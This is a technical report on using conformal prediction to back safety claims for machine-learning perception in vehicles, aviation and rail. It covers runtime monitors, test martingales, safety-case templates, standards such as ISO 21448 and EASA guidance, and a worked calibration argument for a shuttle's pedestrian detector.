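They also tested a warning system for robotic grasping, using synthetic objects. At an error level of 0.05, it missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms for 11% of successful ones. When they replaced its score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system raised false alarms for more than 90% of successful grasps.

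Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alerts can be false when unsafe situations are rare. If one situation in 1,000 is unsafe, a system that catches 95% of these and raises false alarms in 1% of safe situations produces about ten false alerts for each correct one. Drivers may learn to ignore such a system. The bound also refers to what would happen without a warning, which nobody can observe directly once drivers brake in response to alerts. This makes data from service hard to use for recalibration. Luo and colleagues leave the effect of warnings on behaviour to future work.

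### A flight-test monitor in simulation

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, designed a monitor that tells a test pilot when to abort a manoeuvre. They tested it only in simulation, with a linear flight model from members of the US Air Force's test pilot school. The simulated pilot moved the rudder one way and then the other, for one second each. The aircraft's parameters varied at random between runs, and a run became unsafe when the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g.

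The monitor uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead. It compares the distance from this prediction to the nearest unsafe example with the distance to the nearest safe one. Conformal calibration turns the difference into a risk value between 0 and 1, and the pilot aborts if the value reaches the chosen error level.

Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten datasets, each with 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 runs. Its average miss rate stayed below the bound at every error level they tried. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration itself, separated safe from unsafe runs at least as well, but it can be used only when the safety limit is a known formula.

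With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest error level that doesn't trigger a constant alert is 1/51, or about 2%. The 0.25-second warning is barely long enough for a simple human reaction, and the aircraft needs more time to respond. The trial did not test whether the alert prevents accidents, because the simulated pilot never reacted to it. Feldman and colleagues propose adding a model of the pilot's reactions.

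### Landing monitors on synthetic images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. They listed conformal prediction as a possible basis for a monitor but did not test it. Their results are still relevant because a conformal threshold needs a warning signal that separates correct from wrong detections.

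The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the operational design domain. The second compares simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checks for unusual values inside the detector's network. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, and the detector made an error on 20.2% of them. The rates below are calculated from the published shares of correct and wrong rejections.

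| Monitor | Images rejected | Detector errors among rejected images | Detector errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Network values | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues point out that the three monitors together catch about half of the errors. But the monitors reject 41% of the images, and rejecting images at random at that rate would catch 41% of the errors. Only the monitor for network values does clearly better than chance on these images.

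The image monitor rejected many more images when the researchers added fog, blur or noise. In the strongest fog it rejected 95% of images, leaving undetected errors in only 1.2% of all images. The pilot then has practically no camera guidance, so the safety case must include another way to land. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Conformal calibration could limit the share of errors that such monitors miss, but with signals this weak the monitors would also reject most correct detections.

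### Conformal test martingales

A monitor for single situations doesn't tell the developer whether the calibration data still represent current conditions. Conformal test martingales, which Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced in 2003, test this while the system operates. A martingale is a mathematical model of a gambler's capital in a fair game. The test starts with a capital of 1 and bets against exchangeability whenever a new labelled example arrives:

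1. Compute the nonconformity score of the true answer and compare it with all n scores so far, including itself. The p-value pₙ is the number of larger scores plus u times the number of equal scores, divided by n, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the capital by f(pₙ). The betting function f is never negative, and its average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1.

If the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, whatever the earlier ranks were. The p-values are then independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, so every bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. Suppose the developer stops and raises an alarm when the capital reaches c. If this had a probability above 1/c, the expected capital at that point would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. Hence

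P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

With c = 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however often the developer checks.

Suppose f doubles the capital if the p-value is at most 0.1 and multiplies it by 8/9 otherwise. With a large calibration set, such p-values correspond to misses at an error level of 0.1. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the capital reaches 100 after about 100 examples on average. Detecting an increase in the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 12,000 examples with a bet designed for that change.

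The capital shrinks while nothing changes, and after 1,000 ordinary examples it would typically be so small that detecting the doubling would take more than 900 further examples. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by adding 1 to the capital before each bet. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least c examples before a false alarm, so c has to be much larger than 100 for a long service life.

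Like adaptive conformal inference, the test needs labels, which arrive late for a driving system. A score based on the image alone needs no labels and can detect unfamiliar input. But it can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, or miss a camera shift that makes the reported positions wrong while the images still look normal. Successive frames are not exchangeable even when conditions stay the same, so they also cause alarms. Using one score per drive avoids this, but the developer then needs about 100 labelled drives to notice that a 10% miss rate has doubled. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of exchangeability, since the bet may not suit the change that occurred.

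### Missing field records

No published field record appears to give operating time, observed misses and incidents for a conformal method in safety-related service. None of the warning-system, flight-test and landing studies tested hardware in operation. Researchers have run conformal planners on laboratory robots, but only in short trials under conditions they chose.

A useful field record would give the software version for every run and the true answers for a random sample of runs. Checking only the runs with alerts or incidents would leave out misses that caused neither, which also count against coverage.

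## Safety cases and standards that cite conformal guarantees

Without field records, a developer who wants to rely on a conformal guarantee has to justify it in writing before the system enters service. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence began discussing such arguments in 2021. They have written proposals and background material but no rules, and they disagree about how useful the guarantee is.

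### The Toulouse white paper

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, describe seven challenges for certifying systems that contain learned components. The contributors came from Airbus, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and other firms, and worked together in the DEEL research programme. They discuss conformal prediction under the first challenge, probabilistic assessment, as an alternative to softmax outputs, which they warn against reading as probabilities.

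They also compare conformal prediction to calibrating predicted probabilities against observed ones, which is misleading. Conformal prediction does not make a score of 0.95 for "pedestrian" a 95% probability that the object is a pedestrian. An engineer who took the comparison literally might wrongly enter the score in a fault tree, a diagram for combining failure probabilities.

The white paper is more useful on how test results relate to safety targets. Developers count errors per image, whereas safety engineers count failures per hour, so converting one to the other depends on how often the system has to recognise something. Delseny and colleagues assume one obstacle per minute in a city and one per hour in the countryside. A detector that fails on one obstacle in 1,000 then has 0.06 failures per hour in the city and 0.001 in the countryside. A safety case that quotes a rate per hour must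 therefore also state how often the system encounters obstacles.

Delseny and colleagues find "no solution" to the question of how errors on a dataset relate to errors in operation. They consider a theorem that bounds the operational error by the training error plus a margin that grows with the model's complexity. For a network with a complexity of 100,000 and a margin of 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires about 10¹⁵ training examples. Testing on data kept out of training requires far fewer, because the bound then doesn't depend on the network's complexity. About 300,000 independent examples without a failure can show an error rate of at most 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. Conformal calibration has the same advantage. But all these calculations assume that the examples come from the conditions of use, so they leave open the harder question of how the errors relate when those conditions differ from the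 dataset.

In the white paper, Delseny and colleagues also suggest where a conformal error level could enter a specification. In civil aviation, engineers set numerical failure limits for hardware but not for software. Delseny and colleagues argue that learned components have random errors as well as systematic ones. They write that if software standards covered random errors, the acceptable error rate should be part of the system specification, as it is for hardware.

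The white paper has no regulatory force, and its authors call it a snapshot of work in progress. An EASA employee was among the reviewers, but under the paper's disclaimer, its content does not commit the reviewers or their employers. In a presentation, Pagetti (2022), a member of the group, listed the paper's intended recipients, including the joint European and American working group on machine learning in aviation and those working on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles.

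### The Adelard templates

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems under contract to Dstl, the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, learned sensors and later changes to the system. Each lists defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, such as test data that cover too few situations.

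Bloomfield and colleagues discuss conformal prediction in an appendix of background material. They stress that the stated confidence is "confidence in the *algorithm* rather than in the prediction", and that the algorithm may return an empty set or a set of all labels. They suggest using conformal prediction in a guard, a monitor that checks whether a sensor's output can be trusted. The guard would use the confidence and credibility of the most plausible label. Confidence is the highest level at which the prediction set contains only that label, and credibility measures how well the label fits the calibration data.

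The appendix defines credibility incorrectly. Credibility is usually calculated by finding, for each possible label, the share of calibration examples that fit the model at least as well as the new object with that label, then subtracting the lowest share from one. The appendix subtracts the second-lowest share instead, which makes credibility equal to one minus confidence. The table compares a clear image of a pedestrian with an unfamiliar object, and in both cases signpost has the highest share of the three labels.

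| Object | Share for pedestrian | Share for cyclist | Confidence | Credibility, usual definition | Credibility, definition in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pedestrian | 30% | 99% | 99% | 70% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar object | 98% | 99% | 99% | 2% | 1% |

A guard that requires a credibility above 5% accepts the pedestrian and rejects the unfamiliar object under the usual definition, but rejects both under the definition in the appendix. The coverage theorem also limits how often the guard rejects familiar objects when it uses the usual definition. A credibility of 5% or less means that the prediction set at an error level of 0.05 is empty. An empty set always misses the true label, so this happens for at most 5% of exchangeable objects on average. There is no such limit on the share of unfamiliar objects that the guard accepts.

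The appendix also requires the calibration set to come from the same distribution as the training set. The theorem requires only that the calibration data be exchangeable with the data in operation. A developer who calibrates on part of an old training archive would meet the appendix's condition but could still have too little coverage on the road.

### A validation pipeline from Airbus and Madrid

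*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a ten-step procedure, developed at Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid, for validating learned models in industry. The main example is a network that predicts how close parts of an aircraft fuselage are to failure, using 26 inputs such as the loads on the structure. For each of six kinds of failure, it outputs a reserve factor, which is larger when failure is less likely.

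For one kind of failure, the network's predicted reserve factors match the true values almost perfectly, with a coefficient of determination of 0.999. Large errors are rare, but in some of them the network dangerously overestimates the reserve. Lacasa and colleagues therefore examine the whole distribution of errors and look for regions of the aircraft where errors are unusually large.

The last step comes close to split conformal prediction, although the paper never names the method. The developer takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the errors on a calibration set, adds them to each new prediction, and checks the coverage on separate validation data. For large calibration sets, this gives almost the same intervals as conformal calibration of each end. Lacasa and colleagues estimate the percentiles by bootstrapping, or recomputing them on many random resamples of the data. Unlike the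 conformal rank formula, bootstrapping does not guarantee coverage for small samples.

Two parts of the procedure need correction before anyone uses it in a safety case, and the first is the pass criterion. The developer may accept a prediction interval if the required coverage of 95% lies within the confidence interval for its measured coverage. With little validation data, that confidence interval is wide and the test is easy to pass. If 17 of 20 validation points are covered, the measured coverage is 85%, but the confidence interval runs from about 70% to 100%, so the prediction interval passes. A safety claim needs the lower end of the confidence interval to be above the required coverage.

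The other is the way the pipeline combines intervals. Lacasa and colleagues also compute intervals from the errors at similar outputs and at similar values of each input, which gives 28 intervals per prediction. The overlap of all 28 is the least conservative choice, although they describe it as the most conservative. The overlap misses the true value whenever any one of the intervals misses it. If two intervals each have 95% coverage, their overlap may have only 90%, and for 28 intervals the same reasoning guarantees no coverage. The conservative choice is the smallest interval that contains all 28. The paper gives measured coverages of about 95% for three of the individual models but no figure for the overlap.

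In December 2025, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues made the connection to conformal prediction explicit, presenting their guarantee for small calibration sets as a contribution to certifying such models. The pipeline and the later paper are both research proposals, and neither reports that an aviation authority has accepted its intervals as evidence.

### Doubts about the remedy

In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) compared safety targets with the performance of learned models in one railway and one automotive example, and found that the models fell far short. They described and questioned five remedies: combining different models, monitoring, letting the model reject uncertain inputs, conformal prediction, and using several successive images.

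Conformal prediction may not close such a gap, because calibration doesn't make the detector more accurate, and at strict error levels the prediction sets may be so large that the vehicle hardly moves.

Combining models has a different weakness, which is that they can fail on the same inputs. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. If they share a tenth of their misses, for example people in dark clothing, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Delseny and colleagues note that it is difficult to build learned components that differ enough to prevent shared failures.

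In 2024, Mekki-Mokhtar, Appere and Machrouh argued that the reliability of learned components levels off at around one error per 1,000 outputs, an error rate several orders of magnitude too high for safety-critical functions. They concluded that fault-tolerant designs and careful development could not make up the difference, even together. Detectors have improved since then, and the levelling-off may not be permanent. But the developer of a much better detector would still need enough independent data to show how reliable it is.

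### What the standards support

Delseny and colleagues judged in 2021 that existing standards, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, did not properly address the new kinds of error. Pagetti made a similar point in 2022 and singled out the learning phase as the main omission. Two more standards have since appeared, ISO 21448 in 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024.

ISO 21448 allows for statistical evidence. According to Patel and Jung, it requires the remaining risk of a driving function to meet acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle, and it uses performance targets for parts of the system without defining the term. A developer could state a pedestrian detector's error level as such a target, but would have to derive it from the criterion for the vehicle. An example of a statistical argument in an annex assumes a single environment and doesn't state what holds in another. The standard also requires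 developers to evaluate triggering conditions, such as rain, that can lead to hazardous behaviour, so one coverage figure averaged over all weather is not enough for the analysis. Patel and Jung propose using Learn then Test, which the standard doesn't require.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Patel and Jung report that it addresses AI systems that meet their safety requirements for only some of the possible inputs. The developer must identify this limitation and report it to those responsible for the larger system. For example, if a conformal claim covers only daylight, the vehicle's designers need to know so that they can restrict the AI system's use or add another safeguard. Conformal evidence is compatible with this rule, but the rule is not an endorsement of it.

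In aviation, a developer would look to three sources from EASA: its concept paper on machine learning, the results of its machine-learning approval project (MLEAP), and the detailed specifications it proposed in November 2025. The concept paper gives guidance, the MLEAP results inform later rules, and the proposed specifications are not binding until EASA adopts them. Neither EASA's general interest in statistical assurance nor its employee's review of the Toulouse white paper amounts to approval of conformal prediction. An applicant should quote the exact passage that supports the planned evidence and agree with EASA on its use before collecting the data.

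### A worked fragment for the pedestrian detector

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that an argument in a safety case is the reasoning that links the evidence to a claim. As a hypothetical example, a driverless shuttle uses the pedestrian detector on a fixed route in one town, at up to 20 km/h, in daylight and without snow or fog. Its planner treats a disc of 2 m radius around each reported pedestrian as occupied and slows the vehicle to walking pace if the disc reaches into the shuttle's path.

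The unit is a run, defined as six minutes of driving in which at least one pedestrian comes within 20 m. Leaving out empty streets prevents them from diluting the error rate. The developer makes two claims for this route, these conditions and one software version:

- Position claim: in at most 1% of runs is a reported pedestrian within 20 m ever outside the disc. The confidence is 97.5%.
- Detection claim: in at most 1% of runs does the detector fail to report a pedestrian within 20 m for more than half a second. The confidence is 97.5%.

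The detection claim is necessary because an unreported pedestrian has no disc. In half a second at full speed, the shuttle travels 2.8 m.

The evidence comes from 555 runs with the planner in control and a safety driver on board. For the position claim, the score of a run is the largest distance between a reported and a true position. Before the trial, the developer decides to use the second-largest of the 555 scores as the threshold. Suppose it is 1.4 m. Coverage at this threshold is below 99% only if at most one of the 555 runs is among the hardest 1%, which has a probability of 2.5%. If the reference positions are accurate to 10 cm, adding this error gives a radius of 1.5 m.

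The planner still uses its 2 m discs, which contain the 1.5 m discs, so coverage is at least as high. A smaller radius would also change how the shuttle drives and how pedestrians react, so the recorded runs would no longer represent the shuttle's behaviour.

For the detection claim, annotators watch the complete recordings and count the runs in which the detector went too long without reporting someone. The claim passes if they find at most one. Each claim has at most a 2.5% chance of passing when it is false, so the confidence in both together is at least 95%. If the safety driver has to brake for a pedestrian, the run counts as a failure under both claims.

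The table lists each part of this argument with its type of support and a possible defeater. The binomial calculation covers only the first row.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Type of support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 555 runs support a claim about new runs | Binomial calculation | Proved for independent runs from one distribution | Developer changed the threshold rule after seeing the scores |
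| Recorded runs are independent | Random selection across days and vehicles | Judgement | All runs come from three shuttles |
| Recorded runs represent later service | Trial covers a full year of the planned timetable | Judgement, supported by traffic counts | A school opens on the route |
| Detector was final before calibration | Version records | Judgement after inspecting the records | Someone tuned the detector on the recorded runs |
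| Reference positions are accurate to 10 cm | Surveyors remeasure a random sample | Measured | Errors are larger for people in groups |
| Detector rarely overlooks pedestrians | Count of runs with long gaps | Measured | Annotators overlook the same people |
| Shuttle stays within the stated conditions | Tests of the monitor | Measured | Monitor does not recognise light fog |
| Planner avoids harm if its discs are correct and gaps are short | Analysis of a motion model and track tests | Proved for the model, measured on the track | A child runs faster than the model allows |

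The monitor checks the light, the weather, the shuttle's position on the route and a self-test of the camera. If a value is outside the permitted range, the shuttle stops and an operator takes over. The developer has to run the same monitor on the recordings and calibrate only on driving that it accepts, because otherwise the calibration data would differ from the data in service. The light and the route are easy to check, but recognising unfamiliar images is much harder. Delseny and colleagues write that monitors for unfamiliar images are a subject of research and that nobody can guarantee their reliability.

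The claims also need conditions for withdrawal. They lapse immediately if the developer changes the network, the camera, the planner or the route. Annotators also check 100 randomly chosen runs every three months, and the developer withdraws both claims if six or more runs contain a failure of either kind. If the true failure rate is 2%, the limit for the two claims combined, the developer would wrongly withdraw them after 1.5% of checks. Each check has a 94% chance of detecting an increase to 10%, but only a 38% chance of detecting an increase to 5%. Detecting smaller changes reliably would require more labelled runs.

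### The case for and against at high criticality

Andéol and Masséna (2025), in *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*, call conformal prediction "an ideal tool" for the certification needs of machine learning. They add that it is still difficult to adapt to complex vision systems, because many methods cover only an object's position or its label. The shuttle example shows some of the advantages. The claims state an error rate, a unit and the conditions of use, so an assessor knows what to challenge without having to understand the network's weights. After retraining, the developer can repeat the same procedure with new runs, but would have to redo any argument based on the old network's inner workings.

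The main objection is the amount of data required. For large aeroplanes, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is an average of one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion independent hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Conformal calibration has the same problem. Coppola and Mazo also object that coverage is not a bound on the probability of failure.

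Judgement is an even greater problem at this level. Suppose an assessor believes there is one chance in 1,000 that the recorded data do not represent conditions in service, and that the system would then fail once in 1,000 hours. This doubt alone adds one failure per million hours to the expected rate, a thousand times the permitted value. More data of the same kind would not reduce the doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues say that combining such doubts numerically is a research topic and that the approach will be qualitative in many situations. The 95% confidence in the shuttle example therefore applies only to the binomial calculation, not to the whole safety case.

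These objections matter most when the conformal guarantee is the main protection against a fatal accident. Citing it is easier to justify when an independent safeguard, such as emergency braking with its own radar, can catch the misses, because engineers can then use the guarantee to work out how reliable that safeguard has to be. If the detector fails in 2% of six-minute runs, about one run is affected every five hours. If the target is at most one collision from this cause in 100,000 hours, the safeguard may fail in at most one of 20,000 affected runs. Showing that by testing would take about 60,000 independent trials without a safeguard failure, under the conditions in which the detector fails.
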